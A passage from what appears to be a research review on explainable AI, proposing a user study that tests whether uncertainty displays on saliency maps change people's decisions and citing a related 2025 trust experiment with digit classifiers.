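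None of these studies showed people an image with a saliency map and its spread and then scored their decisions. Such a test should include wrong predictions and misleading maps, and compare three groups who see the map alone, the map with its spread, or the map with a spread taken from another image. If the borrowed spread changes decisions as much as the real one, readers are responding to the presence of an uncertainty display rather than the information in it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used a similar control. Participants rated two digit classifiers with the same accuracy, one of which marked badly written digits as uncertain while the other did the opposite.
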